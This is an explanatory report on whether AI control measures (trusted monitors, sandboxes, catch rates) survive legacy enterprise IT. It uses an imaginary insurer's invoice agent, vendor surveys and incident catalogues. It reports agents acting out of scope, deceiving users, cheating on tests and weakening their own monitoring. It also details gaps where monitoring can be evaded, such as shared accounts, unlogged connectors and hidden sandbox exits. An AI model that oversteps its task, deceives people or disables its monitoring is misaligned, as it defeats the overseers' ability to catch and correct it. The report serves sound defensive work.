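# Whether AI control protocols survive messy legacy enterprise infrastructure

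## What AI control promises and what it assumes about an organisation

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm an AI agent could do, even if nobody can be sure the agent is safe. Its main tools are monitoring what the agent does and restricting where it can act. The idea comes from AI safety research, and researchers usually test it in small, purpose-built environments where they know every program, login and record. Companies run their agents among software that has accumulated over decades, with several login systems, records scattered across departments and machines that staff are afraid to change. Whether a laboratory result still holds there depends on a few conditions, most of which concern the organisation more than the AI.

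### Agents, training and control

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools, with little or no human input at each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats the process. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as a database query or a payment instruction, and feeds the results back to the model. An organisation can also use the harness to make the agent wait for approval before certain steps.

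When a chatbot gets something wrong, a person still has to act on the bad answer before it does damage. An agent's mistake is already an action. That is why agent failures can do more harm, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts: people have fewer chances to step in.

The first defence against this is to train the model to behave well. Developers reward answers that human raters approve of and train the model to handle hostile requests. Both methods help, but approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and a model can learn something nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced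 identical behaviour throughout training, so the researchers could not have learned which one the agent was doing by watching it on the training levels.

AI control assumes that training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing. Good training makes an agent less likely to attempt serious harm, while control is meant to make the attempt fail. The difference matters because a company that rents a model from a developer has almost no say over its training but does decide what the agent can access and who monitors it. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom start from a similar assumption in their joint guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it.

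An organisation wants AI control to provide a control guarantee, which is a claim that the organisation will prevent an agent's harmful actions, or catch them in time, at a stated rate.

### Monitors and sandboxes

A trusted monitor is a model, usually weaker than the agent but believed safe, that reads the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. The reason for using a weaker model is that people can more easily vouch for one that lacks the ability to carry out an elaborate plan, and spotting a bad payment often takes less skill than arranging one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists oversight by people combined with weaker, relatively trusted systems among the open research problems. It also notes that nobody has verified the overseeing models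 either, so calling a monitor "trusted" reflects someone's judgement that it is safe.

When the monitor flags an action, the surrounding software can record it, block it, hold it for a person to review, or shut the agent down. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues judge such measures versatile and often effective, though weaker against deliberate attempts to defeat them. They call the field of AI control "nascent".

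A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs with its network connection off by default and can edit files only in its own workspace. A coding agent can do much useful work within those limits, but an agent that pays invoices has to reach the accounts and, through them, the bank. The safety report also notes that a sandbox limits harm by restricting what the agent can do directly, and that some jobs require direct action. A business agent's sandbox therefore has deliberate openings, and its value depends on somebody knowing where they all are.

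### What "80% of harmful actions caught" means

To test how well these measures work, testers give the agent a batch of ordinary tasks and, in some runs, have it attempt a harmful act they have defined beforehand, such as paying an account that does not belong to the supplier. The monitor gives every action a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Because the testers planted the harmful acts, they know which actions should be flagged and can count how often the monitor is right.

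Suppose the test included 200 planted harmful acts and the monitor flagged 160, which gives the 80%. With 200 trials, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 74% to 85%. That uncertainty is tolerable, but the factors the figure leaves out are a larger problem.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. Testers can raise the catch rate by lowering the threshold for an alert, but this also produces more false alarms, so a catch rate quoted without its false alarm rate means very little. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of harmless actions. An agent that takes 12,000 actions a day then produces 120 false alarms a day, or about 2,500 in a month of working days. If the agent attempts one harmful act that month and the monitor flags it, reviewers have to find that alert among about 2,500 false ones.

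What happens after a flag also matters. An agent might make ten harmful attempts, each with the same 80% chance of being flagged.

| What follows a flag | Harmful acts that succeed, on average |
|---|---|
| Staff shut the agent down at the first flag, before the act takes effect | about 0.25 |
| Software blocks each flagged act, but the agent keeps running | 2 |
| The flag goes into a queue that nobody reads in time | 10 |

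The monitor is equally good in every row. These calculations are still optimistic, because they treat each attempt as independent. A monitor that misses one kind of harmful act will probably miss the same kind again. The 80% is also an average over the acts the testers thought of, and an agent intent on harm has no reason to limit itself to those.

The test setting also inflates the results. The testers have typically started every agent themselves. Every action passes through software they control, so the record is complete, and the sandbox has only the exits they gave it. A reviewer, or a simple rule standing in for one, responds to each flag, and there is always time to respond because no real money moves.

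### Seven conditions

Anyone who carries the 80% over to a real organisation takes the following for granted.

1. The organisation knows every agent on its systems. Somebody has to connect the monitor to each agent, and an agent missing from the list runs unwatched. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a trusted registry of agents, which staff periodically compare with the agents that are actually running. Since some agents can start further agents to handle part of a task, a list drawn up at launch goes out of date.

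2. Each action traces to one agent. A reviewer with an alert in hand needs to know which agent to stop and what else it has done. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore Consensus, want every action to lead back to a particular agent, to the person or body it was acting for and to the permission it had.

3. The monitor sees every action. The 80% applies to actions that reach the monitor. For the rest the catch rate is zero. Log coverage is the share of an agent's actions that leave a record the monitor or an investigator can read, and it needs measuring before anyone can combine it with the test result into an estimate for the whole organisation.

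4. The boundary has known exits. A sandbox limits harm only if staff can name every system, folder and connection through which the agent can affect the outside world, including what those systems pass on to others.

5. The test environment resembles the real one. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that many existing security tests for agents shift with small changes of wording and "only partially capture real-world deployment conditions". There is a further reason for caution, which is that models can now often detect that they are in a test, and the Singapore Consensus counts this among the things that make test results less trustworthy.

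6. Someone reviews the alerts. That person needs the time, the knowledge and the authority to act, and also some resistance to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves.

7. Staff can stop the agent in time. Containment means stopping an agent and cutting off its access after something has gone wrong. In the Singapore Consensus the standard is higher than an off switch: operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, by means the agent cannot tamper with. "In time" refers to the harm, so the deadline may be months away for a badly filed document and seconds away for a bank transfer.

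Little in this list is new to a security department. Much of it overlaps with the Singapore Consensus's ten principles for managing agents, which include traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight. But those principles are advice about what an organisation should build, while a control guarantee assumes the organisation has already built it.

The safety report recommends considering defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that one can make up for another, because individual safeguards have limits. Its definition requires the layers to be independent. In an ordinary company they often are not, so one unmet condition can disable several of them. For example, an agent missing from the registry escapes three layers, because no monitor reads its actions, no reviewer gets an alert about it and nobody has a plan for switching it off.

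### The insurer and its systems

An imaginary but typical insurer uses an agent to pay about 1,200 invoices a day from the garages, builders and law firms that work on its customers' claims. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching claim, compares the amount with the approved estimate and enters the payment. At around ten actions per invoice, that makes 12,000 actions a day, the figure used in the earlier calculation.

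This ought to be a favourable case. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. Their example of the simplest setting is an internal claims-processing pipeline, where one organisation controls every agent and can govern the whole on its own authority. The insurer owns all the systems involved, but how far it can exercise that authority over them depends on some mundane parts of its IT.

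An identity system records who may log in and what each person may do. The insurer has a modern one for staff and the newer cloud applications, and an older one inside its mainframe, the large central computer it bought in the 1990s. The older system keeps its own list of users, so when an employee leaves, someone has to close the account in both.

Software also needs to log in, and it does so through a service account, a login meant for programs rather than people. Several programs often share one account, because creating a new one on an old machine can take weeks of paperwork. Newer systems also issue access tokens, digital keys that let software act on a system without logging in again. A token works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone cancels it. Some tokens expire within the hour, while others never do. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys and tokens are easy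 to steal and misuse when they stay the same for long periods or when several agents share them.

Most systems keep a log, a running record of events that gives at least the time, the account and the action. Each system keeps its log in its own format and location. Central log collection copies these records into one store, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) product, so that security staff can search them without going from machine to machine. A monitor that reads only this store will miss any action whose record is never copied there.

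Shadow IT is software that staff use without the IT department's approval or knowledge. Shadow AI is AI tools and agents used in the same way. Staff rarely mean harm; they use these tools to get their work done when the approved tool is slow or does not exist.

Finally, legacy systems are old software or hardware still in use that is hard to change, patch or connect to modern security tools. The insurer's payment ledger, which runs on the mainframe, is one example. It is also the system of record for payments, which means the insurer treats the ledger as correct if it disagrees with the cloud application about whether a garage has been paid. Old systems often have this status, which is a large part of why companies keep them. As a result, the actions with the most serious consequences tend to take place on systems that keep poor records of activity.

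The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would keep an agent away from a payment ledger, but the insurer's managers reasoned, correctly, that paying invoices is routine.

### One invoice, from mailbox to bank

A garage emails an invoice for £2,340 to a shared mailbox, where the approved agent will pick it up. Some months ago, a team in the claims department set up its own small agent to tidy badly formatted invoices, and the IT department doesn't know about it. If the tidying agent alters a figure or a bank account number, the approved agent receives a neat document, follows its instructions and pays the wrong amount or the wrong account. Its monitor has nothing to flag. The insurer therefore needs to know about every agent in the chain, including those that cannot make payments.

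The approved agent next looks up the claim in the cloud application, where the insurer's conditions are close to those in the laboratory. The agent has its own identity and a token that lasts an hour. The application logs each query and sends the record to the central store within seconds. If the test was sound, the 80% may well hold for this step.

Then the agent has to enter the payment in the ledger. The mainframe does not accept modern tokens, so the agent passes its request to a connector, a small program that logs in to the mainframe with a service account. Two other programs use the same account: a nightly job that reconciles the books, and a reporting tool. If someone finds on Monday that a supplier's bank details changed on Friday afternoon, the ledger's log will show the time and the shared account, but not which of the three programs made the change. The agencies' guidance describes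 a similar case, in which an attacker misuses a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. The payments go through under a trusted identity, and the audit logs look legitimate.

The connector causes a separate problem because the monitor reads the agent's request but not the entry the connector writes. If the two differ, only the ledger's log would show it, and the mainframe copies that log to the central store once a night. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that tools may operate outside an agent system's monitoring boundary, and the insurer's system of record lies just outside that boundary.

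The approved exits from the agent's sandbox are the mailbox, the cloud application and the connector. But the connector can also write to a folder on the mainframe, and a file-transfer program sends everything in that folder to the bank and to a contractor whose project ended years ago. Nobody on the current staff set this up. Reading the sandbox's settings would not reveal this extra exit, because it is on a different machine.

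Before launch, the insurer tested the agent and its monitor on a copy of the cloud application and a simple stand-in for the ledger. The stand-in responded instantly and held clean supplier records. The real ledger truncates long names, lists some garages twice and becomes very slow at the end of the month, so even an honest agent repeats requests and has to choose between near-identical suppliers. This looks suspicious to the monitor because such behaviour never came up in testing, and false alarms increase. Eventually someone raises the threshold to reduce them, and the 80% then applies to a setting the insurer no longer uses.

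The monitor flags the garage's invoice because the bank account on it is new. The alert goes to the security team, whose expertise is in malware rather than suppliers' invoices. A clerk in accounts payable could settle the matter with one phone call, but accounts payable has no access to the alert queue. This process would still meet a checklist requirement that a human look at the alerts.

The mainframe sends its payment file to the bank at six, so somebody has to decide and act before then. Cancelling the agent's token takes a minute and ends its work in the cloud application, but the payment is already in the ledger, waiting to go out in the file. The duty manager could hold it back by disabling the service account and stopping the transfer. That would also halt the reconciliation job and every other payment due that evening, including some to customers whose houses have flooded, so the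 manager wants approval from a director, who is on a train. After six the money is with the bank, and stopping the agent won't stop the payment.

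## What surveys and incident reports can show

The insurer is imaginary, so it can illustrate how a control guarantee fails but not how many real companies have the same shared accounts and forgotten file transfers. Evidence on that comes mainly from surveys of managers about their own organisations and from reports of incidents in which an agent did something it should not have done. Companies that sell security products pay for many of the surveys, and incident reports cover only what somebody noticed and chose to publish. The evidence is still usable because a reader can often work out whether these problems make the numbers too high or too low.

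### How far 202 answers reach

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the August 2026 report *Agents Without Guardrails*. AI agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of their organisations, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026).

Cequence Security, which sponsored the survey, sells a product for controlling agents and advertises it in *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the press release for the report. The press release describes the sample as leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating AI agents. TechInformed adds that 91% of respondents worked in technology functions and 71% were at organisations with headquarters in North America. The results may therefore not apply to a European insurer, and they include few responses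 from departments such as accounts payable. The sponsorship matters more for the choice of questions and headlines than for whether the answers are real.

With 202 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure behind a reported 65% could be anywhere from 58% to 72%. This assumes that EMA drew its respondents at random from all such leaders. Business surveys usually recruit people who have agreed to take part, and the margin doesn't include error caused by differences between those people and everyone else. The margin is also much wider for small subgroups. If 20 of the 202 worked in insurance, a figure for insurers alone would have a margin of about 22 points.

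A bigger difficulty is that the 65% combines incidents of differing severity. The question covered any action outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access". TechInformed reports that the 65% consists of 29% of respondents who had seen measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who had caught a near miss. EMA did not break the impacts down by type or severity, so a leaked customer file and a morning's disruption count the same. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) blurs even this split by giving the 29% as a share of the affected organisations, which would make it 19% of the sample.

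Just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action by an agent. Some of them may have lacked the records to notice one, since 46% of the sample could not easily reconstruct what a given agent had done in the past month. The share who did know of one, 65%, probably understates how many companies have ever had an agent overstep and greatly overstates how many have had one do serious harm.

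The 65% figure is also a share of companies, not the rate per action that a control guarantee needs. The insurer's agent takes about 3 million actions in a year of working days. A single stray query among them would be enough to count the insurer in the 65%, the same as a company whose agents overstep every day.

### Confidence and practice

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 32.7% said they set up new agents with least privilege. According to SecureWorld, 38.1% granted broad access and reviewed it periodically, and 7.9% granted broad access and rarely or never reviewed it. Nearly 11% gave an agent every permission held by the person who deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

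Some respondents must therefore have been confident without good reason. Even if all of the 32.7% who applied least privilege were among the 94% who were confident, at least 61% of the sample were confident without applying it. But the 94% combines 48.5% who were very confident with 45.5% who were only somewhat confident, and the second answer may mean only that nothing had gone wrong recently. Counting only the very confident, the minimum falls to about 16%, or roughly one respondent in six. This smaller group is more worrying because its members had no visible doubts that might lead them to check.

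Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since the question about practice concerned new agents, and a company could grant broad access at the start and trim it later. SecureWorld quotes a different explanation from Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, who says confidence of this kind is "usually measuring compliance". Managers see that a policy exists and that people have followed the steps, and they assume the policy is working. Barr has a product to sell, but his explanation fits the insurer. Its managers would point to the agent's tightly limited identity in the cloud application and might never think of the service account on the mainframe.

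EMA found a second mismatch that deserves less weight. While 92% of respondents were confident that their governance could keep up with changes in agentic AI, 67.8% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. Reviews are meant to hold back agents that aren't ready, so some delays are to be expected, but the report treats them as a sign that governance arrives too late.

The sponsor's interest cannot fully explain such figures, because vendors with similar interests get different ones. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), published by Okta, which sells identity systems, draws on more than 300 security chiefs and other security executives. Fewer than half of the security chiefs could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they had authority to do. Okta's question was more demanding than EMA's, and its respondents were all responsible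 for security. EMA's sample also included chief information officers and IT directors, who are more likely to have approved the agents.

Someone judging a control guarantee should ask for the access list instead of an opinion about it. More than 43% of EMA's respondents had between six and 20 agents, few enough for a person to review one by one.

### A larger survey and a set of interviews

Splunk, a company owned by Cisco, sells observability software, which collects data from running systems so that staff can see what those systems are doing. Its *State of Observability 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering in ten countries, a sample ten times the size of EMA's. The margin of error from chance is about 2 percentage points. However, Splunk asked mostly about the problem its products address, and a large sample doesn't correct for a vendor's choice of questions.

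*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85% of respondents thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. The 58% is the share of respondents who believe their organisation does this well, so it isn't comparable to the 80% catch rate in a control test. Nobody planted invented answers and counted how many the respondents' tools found. A company in that group might catch nearly all invented answers or very few.

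There is some reason to doubt respondents' belief that they are effective at spotting invented answers. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents said they could not measure such things as the quality of a model's responses. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% said both that they were effective at spotting invented answers and that they could not measure this sort of thing. This is the same confidence gap as before, in a different group of people and on a different subject.

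Other answers in the same survey are easier to trust. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 38% of respondents said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI. An engineer who is supposed to be watching an agent will generally know whether anyone has settled that, without measuring anything. Surveys tend to produce better evidence about the arrangements people work with than about how effective those arrangements are.

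Splunk's respondents mainly had experience with agents whose mistakes staff can undo in a minute. Pogorelec notes that common jobs included finding the cause of an outage and adjusting alerts. Their experience was generally good (86% detected problems faster), but it is weak evidence about an agent that pays invoices.

*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, held confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months for its report *Reimagine 2026*. Interviews like these can't establish how common anything is. One executive's statement that shadow AI was ten times the scale of the old shadow IT problem, for example, was an impression. But interviewers can ask why things happen, and several organisations convincingly explained how unapproved agents arise. Their review procedures dated from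 six-month IT programmes. Teams would wait a month for approval to run a two-week experiment, and after a while some stopped asking.

This makes EMA's 67.8% less reassuring. A review that delays a deployment may keep out a bad agent, or it may teach the next team to avoid reviews. We can't tell from EMA's numbers which happened, and AWS's interviews show that the second happens but not how often. AWS also has a commercial interest here, but it is the opposite of Cequence's. AWS rents out the computing power that agents use, so it benefits from a finding that approvals are too slow. Its admission that agents are spreading out of sight is therefore somewhat more persuasive than the same statement from a company that sells a product to fix the problem.

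### Why surveys disagree

Surveys of agent incidents produce very different totals, mostly because their questions differ. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran one for Token Security, which sells identity products for agents. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs, commissioned another. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey covered permissions.

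| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, near misses included | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | An agent-related incident in the past 12 months | 65% |
| Gravitee | A security or privacy incident involving agents in the past 12 months, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, separate survey | Did not say that agents never exceed their intended permissions | 92% |

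Gravitee's figure is higher partly because it includes suspected incidents. The two 65% results match only by coincidence. In the Token Security survey, 61% reported that incidents had exposed data. Even if that means 61% of only the affected organisations, it is about 40% of the whole sample, well above the 29% in EMA's survey who reported any measurable impact.

The disagreement over shared credentials is much wider. A credential is whatever a program presents to gain access, such as a password or an access token. In EMA's survey, 3% of respondents said their agents shared credentials with user or service accounts, or inherited them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), an April review of identity systems for agents, puts the share of organisations running agents on shared API keys at 45.6%. An API key is a secret string of characters that lets one program use another, and it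 often stays valid for years.

Otsuka and colleagues took their figure from Gravitee's report *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports the result more fully: 45.6% of technical teams depended on shared API keys "for agent-to-agent authentication", meaning that agents used the keys to prove their identity to each other. Otsuka and colleagues left out that qualification. The title of a blog post by The Nexus Guard, *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, changed the figure again, from 45.6% of technical teams to 45.6% of agents.

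The sample size also became uncertain as the numbers were repeated. The Nexus Guard attributes the numbers to a report by another vendor, AGAT Software, and to a survey of over 900 people. Gravitee's press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes a December 2025 survey by the polling company Opinion Matters of 750 people at firms with 250 or more employees.

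EMA instead asked whether organisations require a separate identity for each agent. Some 54.5% said they required and enforced this, 32.2% required it without consistently enforcing it, and 3% said their agents shared or inherited credentials. Respondents seem to have picked only one answer, so a company with a rule that half its teams ignore would choose the second, and its shared credentials would not be counted in the 3%. In all, 45.5% of EMA's respondents did not claim to enforce separate identities. The similarity to Gravitee's 45.6% is a coincidence, but the two surveys conflict far less than comparing 3% with 45.6% suggests.

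Staff at the insurer could truthfully give answers that seem to conflict. The IT director would choose EMA's first answer because the approved agent has its own identity, as the rules require. But an engineer asked how the agent gets into the ledger would describe a login shared with two other programs. Gravitee's sample included heads of engineering and platform teams, who are closer to such details than a chief information officer.

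### Surveys and government audits

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) observes that most of the research the firm sees shows a gap between the deployment of agents and the security programmes meant to protect them. That agreement is some evidence of a gap, but weaker than the same number of independent studies would provide. The sponsors of this research often sell related products, ask similar questions and have no reason to publicise a survey that found no problems.

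Government audit offices such as the US Government Accountability Office and the UK's National Audit Office have no product to sell, and they can examine an agency's records instead of relying on its managers' opinions. They usually publish the agency's response alongside their findings. A survey respondent asked about shared credentials chooses the answer that sounds closest, but an auditor can ask for the list of accounts, see which programs use each one and check whether anyone has changed the passwords.

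Audits have their own limits. Auditors often pick an agency because they already suspect trouble there, so five bad audits don't show that every agency is bad. Government departments also tend to have older systems than the average company. Audits take months, and they may describe arrangements that staff have since changed or use a standard written before agents existed. But shared service accounts, missing logs and software that nobody can patch were common long before agents arrived, so the insurer can learn more about its mainframe from a careful audit of these problems done several years ago than from a new survey about AI.

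Surveys are most useful for deciding what to check first. An audit of a similar organisation shows how to check it and what people tend to find. The insurer's staff can check directly whether its own agent shares an account with something else, so they have no reason to treat 3% or 45.6% as the probability that it does.

### What incident catalogues leave out

Incident reports have the detail that surveys lack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). It contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide its actions). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved some overreach and some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

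METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests of models that AI companies had shared with it. It found another 24 in public documents, which it searched with the help of an AI agent. Of these, 21 came from reports that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the remaining two cases anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which makes the list more relevant to ordinary work.

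These reports can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept the cases that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic accounts for nearly half the catalogue, but a company that publishes detailed accounts of its models' failures will look worse in such a list than one that publishes nothing. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes a much larger catalogue of 698 incidents drawn from online posts, in which the monthly count rose almost fivefold in six months. That rise may have happened because agents were behaving worse, or because more people were using them and posting about incidents.

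METR collected its cases for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it discloses that those companies had some influence over what became public. A company could leave the study without an announcement and could redact its own non-public information. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. These conditions would tend to make the published account milder. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

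After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, METR called on AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The catalogue's most important finding for AI control is that no agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied". This is good news, but a successful erasure would leave little to document, so the catalogue was unlikely to contain many such cases. The condition "if applied" also isn't always met. METR could study transcripts of what the agents had done, whereas the insurer's monitor never captures what the connector writes to the ledger.

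In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. METR's finding is still true of the 44 cases, but it no longer supports the assumption that agents leave monitoring alone. OpenAI did find out, so detection had not failed completely. The condition "if applied" now has to include staying applied while the agent works. A company relying on METR's finding needs to know which accounts can change the monitor's settings or stop logs from reaching it, and whether the agent can use any of those accounts. AWS's report likewise advises setting security limits outside the agent. At the insurer, that means checking what else the connector's service account is allowed to do on the mainframe, including whether it can switch off the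 ledger's log.

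## Finding every agent, including unapproved ones

A monitor can check only the actions it receives. At the insurer, engineers set up the invoice agent's harness to copy each step to the monitor, but nobody connected the harness of the tidying agent in the claims department. The monitor would miss everything the tidying agent did, even if it could recognise every harmful action. The sandbox doesn't help either, because it surrounds only the approved agent. An agent that a clerk starts on a work computer normally runs with the clerk's own access.

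Some protections cover unknown agents. If the ledger rejects any payment over £10,000 that lacks a second approval, it will reject an unknown agent's request just as it would a clerk's. But the monitor's 80% catch rate doesn't apply to such an agent.

### How many agents go unlisted

In EMA's survey for Cequence, 47% of the 202 respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28.2% had only partial visibility. The 47% therefore includes everyone who kept an inventory by hand, which seems harsh on a company with a dozen agents. But an automated inventory contains only the agents its software can detect, so some of the 53% probably have gaps they don't know about.

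A survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran for Token Security in January 2026, supports that suspicion. While 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents, 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, so at least half reported both. 41% had made such a discovery more than once. Some respondents may have been confident because they had just finished a search, and companies that don't search are unlikely to find unknown agents. Still, the repeated discoveries suggest that one search isn't enough. The agents turned up most often in internal scripting and automation environments.

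Reco, which sells software for securing agents, based its August 2026 findings on records from its own product instead of managers' answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, describes the sample as 62 large enterprises in finance, healthcare, retail and consumer goods, and telecommunications. IT or security had approved only 20% of the AI tools. The other 80% include browser extensions and MCP servers, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, so not all of them are agents. MCP servers are small programs that give an agent tools or data through a standard, the Model Context Protocol. The 80% is also a share of tools, so an assistant that 5,000 people use may count the same as an extension that one person tried.

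Reco found that 79% of cloud applications in general had approval, so approval processes exist and AI tools are coming in outside them. Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and medium-sized companies. Reco also examined 500 MCP servers from a public software library and found that 62% could both read local files and connect to the internet. Staff could install these servers, but the sample doesn't show how many they had installed.

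*Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of Europe, the Middle East and Africa released in September 2026 by Veeam, a data protection company. In it, 67% of organisations said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. In Germany it was 79%. The statement is easy to agree with, because the word "fully" makes it true of a company that has lost track of a single workflow.

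Staff surveys mostly measure chatbot use, which isn't the same as running an agent, but they do show how willing people are to hide their use of AI. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. An email asking staff to declare their agents will therefore produce an incomplete list.

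### Four places to look

Most agents send each step to a model on another company's servers, and network logs record the connection. Security products compare the destination with a catalogue of known services. This can reveal even a hastily written agent, if it contacts a known service through the company's network. But *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find agents on Windows computers, points out that the logs don't show which program made the connection. An unapproved script looks the same as an approved agent if both use the same model provider. The logs may also miss laptops that staff use at home, and a model running on the laptop creates no outside traffic.

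Scans of staff computers fill some of those gaps. An ordinary software inventory lists installed products wherever the laptop is, including programs that run a model locally. It doesn't show whether anyone uses them, and it misses scripts that didn't go through an installer. Microsoft's security software now also looks for local agents while they run and links each one to a user and a device. Canale and Soulis note that the tool works from a list of named products, so it can also miss home-made agents.

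Some agents run in a provider's cloud instead of on a staff computer, and reach the company's data through permissions that an employee has granted. The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* describes how easily this happens when someone adds an AI meeting tool and a consent screen requests access to their calendar or files. When they click "Allow", the company's account system issues an access token and records the app, the user and the permissions. An administrator can list these records to find agents that leave nothing on a laptop. Reco recommends starting with permissions that show 60 or more days of activity.

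An entry in that list doesn't show whether the app is an agent. The list also omits agents that use an employee's own password, and it may not show that a supplier has added an agent to an application the company approved years ago. In the Token Security survey, 40% of respondents had found unknown agents in cloud software with built-in automation. The insurer's mainframe has no consent screen, so the list wouldn't cover it. Even so, these permissions deserve attention because attackers can also use them to get in. Vercel (2026), a cloud hosting company, traced a breach to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. An attacker who had compromised the tool took over the employee's work account.

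Purchasing records are easy to obtain and often name the manager who approved the payment, which the other records may not. Expense claims can also reveal a developer paying a model provider for a home-made agent. But both miss free tools. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, compared with 42% who used tools from their employer. Purchasing records also miss agents added as a new feature of software the company already pays for.

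None of these is certain to find the insurer's tidying agent. If a clerk wrote it as a script, the network logs would show little more than a connection to a model provider. The security team could instead start from the shared invoice mailbox and list every account and app that can open it. This takes longer per system, but the insurer needs to do it for only a few, and it works for any kind of agent that has its own login or permission. An agent that uses a clerk's login wouldn't appear separately on the list, so someone would have to ask the clerk about it.

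### A detector for staff computers

Canale and Soulis wanted to know whether a scan could find agents that aren't products. They built a free program called Agent Detector, beginning by sorting agents into nine classes by the traces they leave on a Windows computer.

| Class | Example | Where the clearest traces are |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Nearly everywhere |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Program name, installation records, settings |
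| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Program name, installation records, settings |
| Agents added to a code editor | GitHub Copilot | Installation records, settings, network connections |
| Programs that run a model locally | Ollama | Everywhere |
| Browsers with an agent inside | Perplexity Comet | Program name, installation records, history |
| Toolkits for building agents | OpenAI Agents SDK | Installation records, network connections |
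| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Running processes and network connections |
| Supporting programs | MCP servers | Running processes and settings |

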